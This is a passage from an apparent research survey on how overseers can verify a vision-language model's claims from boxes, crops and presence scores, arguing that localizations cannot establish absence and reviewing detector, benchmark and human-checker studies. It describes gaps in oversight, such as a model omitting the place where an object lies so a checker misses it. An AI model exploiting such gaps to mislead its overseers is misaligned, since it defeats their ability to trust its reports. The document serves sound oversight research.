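Boxes that a system selects itself may help less than correct ones. *Look Twice* (2026) tested ways of highlighting evidence for questions that also require outside knowledge. Drawing the selected box on the image did not consistently help, and showing the model only the cropped region had at most a limited benefit.

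### Whether coordinates help the overseer

All these experiments measure whether locations help a model answer, but an overseer needs to know whether locations help it tell true claims from false ones.

Suppose a model determines directly from the image that the kettle is left of the toaster, then writes two accurate boxes but doesn't use them. The randomization test would show that the model doesn't use its coordinates. But a second reader can still confirm that one box contains a kettle and the other a toaster, and the overseer can compare the boxes' edges. The claim is then well supported, however the model arrived at it.

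If a model didn't use a coordinate to reach its answer, the overseer can't learn from that coordinate how the model reached it. If the kettle's box surrounds a vase, the overseer should reject the evidence but can't conclude that the model mistook the vase for a kettle. The overseer also can't assume that a model with good boxes on this picture will reason well about the next one.

No study appears to have measured how accurately or quickly checkers use points, boxes and crops to catch false claims of different types. Existing experiments cover parts of the question.

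*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides the closest evidence on checkers that are themselves models. Five models judged equal numbers of true and false claims about the relative positions of structures in medical images. Each model judged the same claims both with correct box coordinates that settled them and with correct box coordinates that did not. The models became better at telling true claims from false ones only when the coordinates settled the claims. An overseer deciding whether the kettle is left of the toaster should therefore ask for their horizontal positions, and gains little from additional coordinates that are accurate but irrelevant.

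Whether a checker sees boxes one at a time or together can also affect how often it misses an object that is present. In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026), a model had to decide which of several boxes, if any, matched a description. When it judged each box separately as true or false, it wrongly rejected all of them in 9.3 percent of the cases where the object was present. When it saw the boxes together, either drawn on the image or listed as coordinates, it did so in at most 1.4 percent of those cases.

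Studies of people suggest that marked evidence can make a checker too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), people judged whether a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Highlighting the supporting facts in the text cut their time by nearly 25 percent and helped them recognize correct answers. But they also missed more of the incorrect answers, recognizing only 55 percent of them, barely more than by guessing.

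Radiologists showed a similar pattern, though not consistently. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes from an AI system. All three were more accurate with boxes when the system had found the abnormality. When the system had missed the abnormality, two still improved slightly, but the third's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 16.7 percent. That radiologist had also accepted the system's correct boxes most often, 99 percent of the time. The percentages are consistent with only twelve missed cases, which would suggest a risk but be too few to estimate its size reliably.

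False boxes do less harm if a reader can dismiss them quickly. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* examined 249 videos from swallowed cameras. Although 63.4 percent of the AI system's boxes did not mark a real lesion, doctors averaged 13.7 minutes per video with the boxes and 17.9 without them. In a subgroup of 131 cases, doctors found 98.2 percent of the more serious lesions with the boxes and 82.8 percent without them.

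People also seem to value a location mainly when it is accurate. In a small study in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), participants judged 72.8 percent of a model's coordinates accurate. They rated the accurate ones 3.81 out of 5 for helpfulness and the inaccurate ones 2.26. But a mark that people find helpful won't necessarily help them catch an error.

Most of these checkers could see the whole image or text, unlike the overseer, and none of the studies compared points with boxes. A direct test would give overseers the same true and false claims with points, boxes, crops or no evidence, and record their decisions and the time they took. Some of the false claims would need to be paired with plausible but wrong locations, since those are the ones a careless overseer would accept. Results for true and false claims would need to be reported separately, because an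 average could hide overtrust like that produced by the highlighted text.

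## Why no set of locations can show that something is absent

The model that described the kitchen counter gave locations for the mugs, kettle, toaster and jar, but none for "there is no knife". A model better at pointing couldn't give one either, because a missing knife has no location. Even marking everything else on the counter wouldn't prove that there is no knife, unless the marked locations left no part of the picture where a knife could be.

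### The argument

The boxes for the kettle, the toaster and the jar cover about 8 percent of the picture. Suppose someone edits the photograph only to add a knife at [200,760,420,790], on the bare counter in front of the mugs. The pixels inside the boxes stay the same. If the localization output is also the same, the overseer's coordinate checks give the same results for both photographs, and a second reader who sees only the marked regions has no reason to answer differently. The overseer therefore has the same evidence for "there is no knife" in both cases, although the claim is true only of the original photograph.

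The general argument has four steps:

1. A localization output shows the overseer only what is in the marked regions.
2. If the unmarked part of the picture has room for a knife, there is a possible image that is identical in the marked regions and has a knife somewhere else.
3. If the marked regions contain no knife, there is also a possible image that is identical in those regions and has no knife anywhere.
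4. The evidence fits both images, so it can't establish that there is no knife.

The first step doesn't assume that the model is reliable. If a reliable model always marks the knives it detects, the lack of a marked knife is good evidence that the image contains none. But that evidence depends on the model's record on other images, which the locations don't show.

One good location settles an existence claim, unlike a claim of absence. If the marked region at [200,760,420,790] contains a knife, so does every image that is identical in that region, whatever the rest looks like.

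Locations can still make absence slightly more likely. Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the picture contains one knife, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Finding no knife in the marked 8 percent of the picture lowers that chance to about 48 percent.

The mistake of citing locations as evidence of absence also occurs in practice. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark they had built, in which a simulated robot moves through a house and a model answers questions about what the robot saw. Some questions ask whether an object had disappeared from view by the end of the route. In one example, a bed is visible in only the first two of eight frames. The program that wrote the questions cited only those two frames as evidence that the bed had disappeared.

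The benchmark has 102 questions about such changes, though not all of them necessarily have this defect. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 36.3 percent of them correctly without images and 40.2 percent with the cited frames, a difference of about four questions. Garg and colleagues recommend also citing a later frame in which the bed is no longer visible. That would work because someone can search the whole frame for a bed.

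### Popper's asymmetry

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar asymmetry central to his account of science. An existential statement, such as "there are white ravens", claims that something of a certain kind exists. A universal statement, such as "all ravens are black", covers everything of a kind and is equivalent to denying that there is a counterexample. One white raven proves the first statement and refutes the second. But if there is no limit on where or when the ravens might live, no search can refute the first or prove the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns. Failing to see one in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

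"There is no knife" is a universal statement, since it means that everything in the picture is something other than a knife. Popper was mainly concerned with laws of nature, which apply to all of space and time, but a photograph has a limited number of pixels, and a person who has the whole photograph can check the claim by looking at all of them. The overseer has access to only some of the picture, so the asymmetry still applies to it. Marked regions can prove that there is a knife, which refutes "there is no knife", but they can't prove that there is none.

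### What every possible image has in common

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds*, turn this kind of reasoning into an exact rule. Their dataset, WorldScope, consists of questions about objects on tables, where larger objects may hide smaller ones. A possible world is a complete arrangement of the table that fits everything visible in the supplied photographs. If S is the set of photographs and Ω(S) is the set of possible worlds, a claim q has one of three statuses:

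- true, if q holds in every world in Ω(S);
- false, if q holds in no world in Ω(S);
- non-identifiable, if q holds in some of those worlds and not in others.

Another photograph can rule out possible worlds but can't add any, so a claim that is already true or false keeps its status, while a non-identifiable claim may become true or false.

The rule also applies to an overseer if we treat each complete image as a possible world and the pixels in the marked regions as the evidence. Wang and colleagues do not apply it this way, since their models receive whole photographs. "There is a kettle" is then true because every image with the same pixels in the marked regions contains that kettle. "There is no knife" is non-identifiable because some of those images contain a knife and some don't, so the overseer should record it as undecided, not false.

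To count objects of a given kind, Wang and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the number of different objects clearly visible in at least one photograph. The upper bound equals the lower bound if no hidden space could hold another object, and otherwise they leave it open. Five confirmed mugs therefore support "exactly five" only if no hidden space could hold a sixth.

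Whether there is room for an object depends on its size. A narrow hidden strip of table might conceal a pen but not a laptop, so the same photographs can rule out a laptop but not a pen. Similarly, the unmarked counter in the edited kitchen photograph has room for a knife but might not have room for a second toaster as big as the first.

For training, the researchers also rendered 4,800 groups of three complete tables. The tables in each group look identical from one camera but have different hidden objects. In one group, the hidden region contains no bottle, one bottle or two. As with the edited photograph, a model that sees only the shared view can't know how many bottles there are. Two tables with different answers prove that the view leaves the question open. Wang and colleagues are careful not to treat agreement among all three tables as proof that the view settles it, because a fourth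 table might differ.

### How well models recognize an open question

Of the 5,000 questions in the WorldScope test, 178 are about whether something is present or absent and 871 are about count bounds. The published results are divided by task, so neither group has its own score. The most relevant task gives a model partial views of a table and asks whether a claim is true, false or non-identifiable. Random guessing would score 33.3 percent. Seventeen models without WorldScope training scored between 29.6 and 46.4 percent. Qwen3.8-Max scored highest, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.2 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.8 percent.

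These scores suggest that models are poor at recognizing which questions partial evidence leaves undecided. The scores combine all types of error, so they don't show how often a model claimed that something was absent when it should have called the question undecided.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own model, WorldFlow, which estimates how much of the table the photographs cover. It scored 62 percent on the same task, but only 48 percent on rooms outside its training data. Another task required the strongest answer that the photographs supported, such as a range for a count. WorldFlow answered 55.6 percent correctly, compared with 34 percent for the best model without WorldScope training.

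The researchers then trained a version of WorldFlow without the part that estimates coverage. In unfamiliar rooms, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 37.3 percent on judging claims and from 34.7 to 24.0 percent on giving the strongest supported answer. Its accuracy at finding the first photograph that raises the confirmed count barely changed, from 76.7 to 76.0 percent. This pattern fits the argument, because a model can add a newly visible object to its count without estimating what remains hidden, but it needs that estimate to decide whether the count is complete. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

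### An empty list and a box around everything

An empty list of knife boxes cannot show that there is no knife, because it marks no region and is therefore compatible with any image. A model could return an empty list because there is no knife, because it missed the knife, or because it did not check for one. How strongly the list supports "there is no knife" depends on how often the model misses knives that are there. RelCheck, for example, missed about one in five of the objects in its test pictures.

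A model could instead mark the whole picture with the box [0,0,1000,1000]. This avoids the argument because the box leaves no unmarked area where a knife could be, and the pixels inside it do settle whether there is one. But the box's coordinates are the same for every picture and every absence claim, including "there is no giraffe", so an overseer who sees only text learns nothing from them.

The second reader doesn't gain much either, because it has as much to examine as the original model did and may have to shrink the photograph first. CiteVQA avoids the same problem in documents by banning boxes around entire pages.

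### Tiles, nets and complete lists

Tiles keep the detail that a single large box would lose. A program could cut the 4000 by 3000 photograph into 48 squares, each 500 pixels wide, and ask a second reader whether there is a knife in each one. The overseer can check from the coordinates alone that the squares cover the whole picture. If they do, and the second reader correctly answers "no" for all 48, then no square contains a complete knife. A knife that crosses a border could still be missed, because one square might show only a strip of metal and the next only a black handle. Overlapping the squares by at least the length of a knife avoids this.

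Tiling is a sound way to support a claim that something is absent, but it works by showing the second reader the whole image. If the reader saw only 47 of the 48 squares, a knife could still be in the last one. The reader could also miss a knife that is in the image, so the overseer needs to know how often this happens.

It may be possible to rule out an object without showing every pixel. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) discusses brain scans labelled "no tumor". If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can be, they could use pixels that can't be part of one, spaced more closely than that size. Any tumour would have to include at least one of these pixels, so none could be present.

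The same method would work for a knife if any knife in the picture had to cover a circle at least 60 pixels across. A square grid of points 40 pixels apart would then put at least one point on any knife, because the largest circle that fits between the points is less than 57 pixels across. The grid would have about 7,500 points, fewer than one in a thousand of the photograph's pixels.

A single grey pixel could be on a knife blade, a spoon or the kettle, so the second reader would need to see some of the area around it. But patches 40 pixels wide around each point would cover the whole picture again. The minimum size may also be wrong, since a distant knife looks small and a tea towel might cover most of a nearby one. A net therefore works only when individual pixels are informative and the minimum size is known.

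A list of visible objects can't show that there is no knife either. A model might give boxes for the mugs, kettle, toaster, jar and clock, then claim that nothing else is there. If the list is complete and doesn't include a knife, there is no knife. But "nothing else is there" is itself an absence claim, and a broader one than "there is no knife". Adding more objects doesn't help, because the overseer still can't tell whether the list is complete.

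*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu et al., 2026) describes the same problem with records of automated actions. A verifier can confirm that every record it received is authentic and still not know whether one is missing. A list compiled from those records doesn't help, because it leaves out whatever didn't arrive. The verifier needs independent grounds for knowing which records there should be. A stock list might provide them for a photograph of a shop shelf, but there is usually no such list for somebody's kitchen.

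A model could make its list easier to check by assigning every pixel to a mask with a label, such as "mug", "wall" or "counter". A program could then confirm that every pixel is assigned. But if the model had overlooked a knife, the knife's pixels might be part of the mask labelled "counter". Someone would have to inspect the counter to find it, so this method is a form of tiling with irregular tiles.

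### A crop of the one place that matters

The best objection comes from claims like "there is no lid on this jar". A lid on the jar could only be at the top, so a crop of that area shows everything relevant to the claim. If two images are identical within the crop, the lid is either on in both or off in both. Under the possible-worlds rule, the marked region can therefore settle this absence claim.

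The argument allows a crop to show that a jar has no lid on it, because that claim is about one region and the crop covers all of it. The crop must include the whole rim, and the overseer must know that it shows the right jar. The crop doesn't show that there is no lid in the picture, since the lid might be beside the toaster.

Even for this small region, the location only tells the second reader where to look. The reader's judgement that there is no lid is what supports the claim, and that judgement may be wrong if the lid is clear glass. The reader would answer "I see no lid" whether they had inspected the rim closely or overlooked the lid.

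Small changes to an image can change a model's answer. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a classifier labelled a photograph "ladybug" and gave the same label when all but a small part was masked. Revealing 20 more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. A vision-language model may be more stable on an ordinary crop, but an overseer could also ask about a slightly wider crop to see whether the answer changes.

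The overseer can get better support for an absence claim by asking what is there instead. If it asks "What is at the top of the jar?" and the reader answers "an open rim, with flour visible inside", that answer is hard to reconcile with a closed lid. The absence claim now rests on an existence claim, which another reader can check in the same crop. This doesn't work for the claim that there is no knife on the counter, because no single visible object rules out a knife everywhere else on it.

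### Marking the most likely places

When the possible region is large, an expert may check only the most suspicious parts of it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* describes a radiologist who explains a finding of "no tumor" by pointing to the areas that look most like tumors and saying why they aren't. For the kitchen, a model could mark the knife block, the cutting board and the long, shiny spoon beside the sink. A second reader could confirm that none of these places contains a knife.

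This is better evidence than boxes around the mugs, because it covers more of the places where a knife would probably be. If a knife would be in one of those places 90 percent of the time, ruling them out lowers an initial 50 percent chance that there is a knife to about 9 percent. But the 90 percent comes from knowledge of kitchens, not from the boxes, and a model could conceal a knife by leaving out the place where it was.

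Background knowledge can also rule out whole areas. In a seascape, a search for cats can skip the sea because cats don't live there. But a search for knives in a kitchen could miss some if it skips the wall, because some people keep their knives on a magnetic strip above the counter. An overseer that accepts such an exclusion should record it as an assumption.

Rare objects cause another problem. Very few people have a brain tumour, so nearly all scans that share a given pixel with a healthy scan have no tumour either, and almost any pixel from the healthy scan would seem to be a good explanation of "no tumour". The proposed remedy is to judge explanations against scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and to require the probability of no tumour, given the chosen pixels, to be very close to 1. An adequate explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour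 sites.

A model's overall accuracy can also mislead an overseer. If only 1 in 100 kitchen photographs contained a knife, a model that always answered "there is no knife" would be right 99 percent of the time, whatever boxes it attached. The overseer should check the model's accuracy on photographs that contain knives.

### Not marked, not in the image, not in the scene

"There is no knife" can mean three things. The narrowest is that the model marked no knife, which a text-only overseer can check by reading the output. A broader meaning is that no part of the image shows a knife, and the broadest is that there is no knife in the kitchen. Neither of the broader claims follows from a narrower one, because the model may have missed a visible knife, and there may be a knife out of view behind the toaster or in a drawer.

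Wu and colleagues make similar distinctions for records. A record may be missing from what a verifier retrieved, it may be missing from everything available to the verifier, or it may not have arrived by its deadline. Each claim needs its own grounds. A failed retrieval shows that a record is unavailable only if the search covered every place where the record could have been.

An object can also appear in the image without being in the scene. If a kitchen contained no real knives but a cereal box had a picture of one, the claim "no part of the image shows a knife" would be false, at least on one reading. The overseer should decide whether pictures and reflections count before it asks the question.

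Some objects are only partly visible. WorldScope distinguishes an object that isn't there from one that is completely hidden and one that shows too small a fragment to count. The benchmark of Garg and colleagues records an object as visible only if it covers at least about 33 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, so "not visible" could mean that the object was in view but too small in the image to count. It also doesn't mean that anyone removed the object from the house, because objects in this benchmark disappear when they leave the camera's view.

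The right scope for a claim of absence depends on what the overseer will do with the answer. "No visible knife" is probably enough for a caption. Before a robot tells a parent that the kitchen is safe for a toddler, it would need to know what is in the drawers and behind the toaster, and even a perfect search of the photograph couldn't show that.

### Absence claims inside other claims

Many claims imply that something is absent without using the word "no". An exact count is one example, and the table gives five more. In each case, locations can support only part of the claim, because the rest is about something that isn't there.

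| Claim | What locations can support | What remains an absence claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The only appliances are the kettle and the toaster" | There is a kettle and a toaster | There is no third appliance | A blender |
| "All the mugs are white" | Each marked mug is white | There is no mug of another colour | One blue mug |
| "This is the largest mug" | It is larger than the other marked mugs | There is no larger mug | One larger mug |
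| "The toaster is undamaged" | There is a toaster, and its surface is visible here | There is no damage on it | One dent |
| "The page is unsigned" | There is a signature line, and this is where it is | There is no signature on the page | A signature in the margin |

For "only", "all" and "the largest", the part of the claim left to check is about the whole counter. If the model marks five white mugs and misses a blue one, every region check will succeed even though "all the mugs are white" is false. The overseer can record "the five marked mugs are white" as supported and leave the rest undecided.

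"Undamaged" is easier to support because the relevant region is the toaster, as with the jar's lid. A sharp crop of the toaster can support "there is no visible damage" if a reader would notice a small crack in it. But the photograph doesn't show the back of the toaster, so the crop can't support "undamaged" as a claim about the whole toaster.

A crop of a contract's signature line may show that the line is blank, which is often what people mean by "unsigned". If it matters whether anyone signed elsewhere on the page, the reader has to check the whole page, and the claim "the contract is unsigned" requires checking every page. A text search may not be enough, because OCR software can fail to transcribe a handwritten name.

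Splitting claims this way also helps the overseer find contradictions. *Popper on Scientific Statements* (1978) points out that two statements can't be inconsistent if each only denies that something exists. For example, "there are no black ravens" and "there are no non-black ravens" are both true if there are no ravens. Likewise, "no mug is white" and "no mug is any other colour" are both true if there are no mugs, so the overseer needs one located mug to show that they contradict each other. A model that makes only absence claims will therefore never contradict itself, even if many of its claims are false.

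## Presence scores and answers of "not found"

A model can still output an empty list, a low score or "no" when its target is missing. Unlike a set of marked regions, these outputs can depend on the whole picture, so a detector may report a knife in the edited kitchen photograph and nothing in the original. The overseer then has to judge how strongly the empty result supports the claim that the original contains no knife.

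### A detector that returns no box

Most object detectors propose many boxes, give each one a confidence score for "knife", and drop those below a threshold, without first deciding whether there is a knife. Suppose a knife half under a tea towel scores 0.25 and the long spoon beside the sink scores 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector returns an empty list and misses the knife. At 0.2, it returns both boxes, and the spoon is a false alarm. A threshold of 0.23 would be right for this photograph, but in the next one the spoon may score higher than the knife.

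Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a difficult version of this task in *MissingBench-Verified*. They collected 118 pictures of familiar objects and made a copy of each with one expected part erased, such as the horizontal stabilizer on an airplane's tail. They ran two detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE, on the originals and the copies. In the table, a miss means the detector returned no box for a part that was there, and a false alarm means it returned a box for an erased part. The figures are percentages of the pictures.

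| Detector | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.3, a general-purpose setting | 52.6 | 16.2 |
| OWLv2 | Lowered until it found more than 80 percent of the parts | 19.5 | 58.5 |
| YOLOE | 0.25, its default | 92.0 | 2.6 |
| YOLOE | 0.01 | 30.5 | 45.8 |

Lowering the threshold reduced misses and increased false alarms for both detectors. At its default setting, YOLOE correctly returned nothing for 97.4 percent of the edited pictures, but it also returned nothing for 92 percent of the originals, so its empty lists give almost no information about whether the part is there.

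Some failures came from the wording of the query rather than the threshold. YOLOE couldn't find a Windows start button even at a threshold of 0.01, and OWLv2 marked a bubbler hole as a "drain hole" with a score of 0.2. An empty list may mean the detector doesn't recognize the phrase. Both detectors would probably do better with kitchen knives, which are more familiar targets than drain holes. Even so, an overseer who receives "no knife found" needs to know which detector ran and at what threshold, since the miss rate depends on both.

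### SAM 3's separate presence score

SAM 3, a model from Meta, outlines every object in a picture that matches a short phrase. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) separated deciding whether the object is present from locating it. Judging presence benefits from the whole scene, while locating the object depends on local detail, and they argue that making both judgments for each proposed object can hurt accuracy.

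SAM 3 generates up to 200 proposals. A separate component, the presence token, estimates the probability that the phrase matches anything in the picture. All proposals share this presence score, and the final score of proposal i is

score(i) = p(phrase is present) × p(i matches the phrase | phrase is present).

Suppose the phrase is "knife" and the best candidate in the picture is a spoon, with a match score of 0.9. If the presence score is 0.1, the spoon's final score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Carion and colleagues count only predictions above 0.5, so SAM 3 would correctly return nothing.

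Because the presence score is multiplied by a match score that can't exceed 1, a presence score below 0.5 empties the list however clear the individual proposals are. If SAM 3 wrongly gave "mug" a presence score of 0.4, all five mugs would disappear from the list. The list can also be empty when the presence score is high. With a presence score of 0.7 and a best match of 0.6, the final score is 0.42 and SAM 3 returns nothing, even though it estimates that the object is probably there. An overseer should therefore ask for the presence score as well as the list.

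The match score cannot replace the presence score. SAM 3 learned match scores only from pictures that contained the object named in the phrase, so the score for "knife" estimates whether a candidate is a knife, assuming there is one in the picture. Carion and colleagues suggest fixing the presence score at 1 for tasks such as counting, where the user already knows that the object is there, but with that setting SAM 3 would accept the spoon as a knife.

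The model needs examples of absent targets to learn the presence score, and in 88.5 percent of the picture-phrase pairs in Meta's main training set, the phrase names something that isn't in the picture. Many of these pairs are hard negatives, meaning that an earlier version of the model tended to find the absent thing anyway.

To measure the effect, Carion and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the model's yes or no for each picture with the truth and ignores where the outlines are. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "present" and "absent" answers, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

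MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Training with 30 hard negatives per picture instead of none raised MCC from 0.44 to 0.68, while the score for outlining objects that were present rose only from 62.4 to 62.8. In a separate comparison, adding the presence token raised MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the outlining score by two points.

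SAM 3 had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.82 on a test where people scored 0.94. In a test with 100 pictures that contain the object and 100 that don't, a model could score 0.82 either by being right about 91 of each or by missing 18 of the objects and raising one false alarm. The overseer therefore can't work out the miss rate from the MCC.

Replacing SAM 3's presence score with the judgement of a version of Llama 3.2 raised MCC to 0.86. Meta had trained this version to check whether any matching object still lacked an outline. SAM 3 also struggles with specialist terms, such as aircraft types and medical vocabulary, so a low presence score for an unusual phrase may result more from the phrase than from the picture.

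### PROVE and the lack of evidence

Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, get an absence score without a separate presence component. Their method builds on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 196 square patches. For each patch, it estimates two quantities that are never negative: the evidence that the patch belongs to the described object (e⁺) and the evidence that it doesn't (e⁻). The total for patch i is

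s(i) = (1 + e⁺(i)) + (1 + e⁻(i)),

so a patch with no evidence either way has a total of 2. The absence score is the negative of the largest total in the picture:

A = −max s(i).

If the strongest patch has 14 units of evidence for a knife and none against, A is −16. If no patch has any evidence, A is −2, which is the highest possible value and the strongest sign of absence.

Evidence that a patch isn't part of an object also counts towards the object's presence in the picture. When a picture contains a knife, Nautiyal and colleagues train PROVE to give strong evidence against the patches of counter around it. When there is no knife, they train it to give close to zero evidence either way on every patch, because strong evidence against those patches would make them look like ordinary background around a real knife. Strong evidence against one patch therefore suggests that the object is elsewhere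 in the picture. Counting only the evidence in favour worked slightly worse.

The researchers tested PROVE on gRefCOCO, which pairs photographs with descriptions, some of which match nothing in the picture. A randomly chosen description with no match received a higher absence score than one with a match 84.9 percent of the time for people and 81.3 percent for objects. The researchers then used separate data to set a cut-off at which PROVE would accept at least 90 percent of the descriptions that had a match. On the test pictures, PROVE correctly rejected about two thirds of the descriptions with no match. It also wrongly rejected 7 percent of the descriptions with a match in the set about people and 13 percent in the set about objects, so it missed the 90 percent target for objects.

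PROVE also depended on training with absent targets to recognize when an object was missing. Without it, PROVE located objects just as well but ranked descriptions of absent objects above descriptions of present ones only 56 to 57 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

Low evidence everywhere could have causes other than the object's absence, such as an unfamiliar word or an object too small to register. After PROVE shrank the edited kitchen photograph, the knife in it would be less than 7 pixels high, under half the height of a patch.

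### Matching a sentence that contains "no"

CLIP, a matching model, tends to give the wrong answer if an overseer tries to avoid thresholds by using it to score how well the sentence "there is no knife" fits the picture. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested CLIP on multiple-choice questions with a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly. CLIP chose the right option 69.1 percent of the time when that option described something in the picture, but only 6.8 percent of the time when it only denied something. In one example, CLIP chose a sentence denying a tennis racket over a correct sentence denying a car. CLIP seems to give a sentence a higher score for naming something visible, whether or not the sentence says it is there.

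Pokhrel and colleagues therefore score the positive phrase and reverse the result. If e is the evidence for a knife and c is a reference value between typical present and absent cases, the score for "no knife" is 2c − e. With c at 0.25, evidence of 0.31 gives a score of 0.19, and evidence of 0.18 gives 0.32. For "no knife and no fork", they use the evidence for whichever object has the stronger evidence. They also score sections of the picture separately so that a small object isn't missed.

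Together with other changes, this raised one version of CLIP's accuracy on the same kind of questions from 24.8 to 82.4 percent. That result relied on comparing the answer options with each other, which an overseer with a single claim can't do. Reversing the score doesn't add information, because any knife missed when scoring the positive phrase is also missed in the reversed score. Even the reference value came from another detector's decisions about which objects were present. Pokhrel and colleagues say that their scores are meant to rank descriptions and are not calibrated probabilities of absence or independent verification of a denial.

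### What a low score leaves to inspect

Suppose the overseer receives "knife: presence score 0.03". The score doesn't come with a region, so the overseer can check only that the number lies between 0 and 1. If the image does contain a knife, the overseer can't discover the error from the score. A high score for "kettle" would come with a box, and a second reader could see that the box contained a vase.

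The score therefore describes the model's own search. The same 0.03 could come from a network that responded to every part of the counter, from one that rarely gives high scores to small objects, or from a language model that wrote a plausible number. The overseer can rule out the last case by having a program read the score directly from the detector. PROVE also produces a map of its uncertainty, but when it reports an absence, the map is close to uniform and doesn't show a reader where to look.

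As with an empty list, the score's value as evidence depends on the model's record, in this case how often a knife was present when the model gave a score near 0.03 to a picture with known contents.

### Missing parts that models report as present

Guo and colleagues also tested ten vision-language models on the edited pictures that the detectors had failed on. They asked each model whether a part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original pictures, the models correctly reported the part as visible 93 to 98 percent of the time. On the edited ones, they correctly answered "not visible" from 44.1 percent of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75.4 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Newer models have since replaced several of the ten and may do better.

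The models erred in different ways. Qwen 3.5 Flash labeled 51.7 percent of the erased parts clearly visible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled only 16.1 percent clearly visible, the lowest share among the ten models, but labeled another 39.8 percent hard to see. An overseer that treated "hard to see" as a reason for a closer look would rank these models differently from the published accuracy scores.

An answer of "not visible" can still be reliable when overall accuracy is low. Claude gave that answer for only 1.7 percent of the originals, so with equal numbers of original and edited pictures, about 96 percent of its "not visible" answers would be correct. Its accuracy was low because it seldom gave the answer when it should have. The greater danger here is a false claim of completeness, such as "the toaster has its lever" when the lever has broken off. The 96 percent wouldn't necessarily apply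 to a knife in a bathroom, where the unusual setting would bias a model towards "not visible".

One model with image tools correctly cropped a picture of an airplane to show where the horizontal stabilizer was missing, but its output described the part as "cropped out". A program could crop more widely and add a note telling the reader that the crop covers every place where the part could be, although a strong expectation that the part is present might still override this evidence. Image tools changed accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points for the three models that Guo and colleagues tested with them. More reasoning didn't clearly help GPT-5.2 either.

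Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated detector result saying that the part was not detected. When the models saw this result before first answering, they recognized between 57.6 and 72.9 percent of the missing parts as missing. When they saw it afterwards and could revise their answers, the range was 48.3 to 82.2 percent. Guo and colleagues interpret this as resistance to correct evidence, and the detector result was always correct in these pictures. But the models had no way to know that, and a real detector such as OWLv2 missed more than half of the parts at its general-purpose threshold. A careful judge should give limited weight to "not found" from such a detector. To show whether a model weighs the evidence well or merely defers to it, the experiment would need to include false "not found" results for parts that are present.

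### Correct answers without a close look

POPE, the yes/no benchmark that several correction pipelines used, makes absence look easier to judge. It has 500 photographs from the COCO collection, whose annotators marked objects of 80 kinds. Each photograph comes with questions about three marked objects and three unmarked ones. The unmarked objects are chosen at random in one version and are common objects in another. In the adversarial version, they are objects that often appear with those in the picture, such as a knife when the photograph shows a fork.

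*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the image this benchmark requires. A vision-language model converts a picture into a series of image tokens, each mainly representing one patch. When the researchers randomly deleted 75 percent of these tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3 4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B fell by only about 3 percent. Two larger models showed no steady decline. The remaining tokens may have carried some information about the deleted patches, because the encoder mixes information between patches. But most models also stayed well above chance when the researchers blacked out parts of the picture itself.

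With no image, the models did little better than guessing, so they do use the picture, but they may often need only a rough impression of the scene. When Lan and colleagues replaced the object in question with an unrelated one, the models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 percent of cases. The original answer was "yes" for all of these pictures, so the test shows directly only that surroundings can lead to a false "yes". Surroundings can probably lead to a "no" in the same way. A model can correctly answer that there is no giraffe in a kitchen without examining the counter, but the same shortcut would miss a toy giraffe behind the toaster.

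An overseer can partly test for this by asking the same question without the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Mirage Probes* and treat an answer as suspect if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image. A suspect "no" may still be true, and the model may have used the image to reach it. But if the model answers "no knife" just as confidently without the photograph, its confidence isn't evidence that it examined the photograph.

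### Errors in the human labels

The miss rates an overseer relies on also depend on people labelling the pictures correctly. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people reexamine every photograph in POPE and agree on new labels. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3 percent were wrong and 13.8 percent were ambiguous, compared with 1.7 percent and 4.3 percent of the "no" labels.

People's absence labels were more accurate than their presence labels, partly because a randomly chosen object is usually absent from a photograph. Only 0.3 percent of the "no" labels for random objects were wrong, compared with 2.2 percent in the adversarial version and 2.6 percent for common objects. The original annotators had missed people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from lookalikes, such as a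 scooter labelled as a motorcycle.

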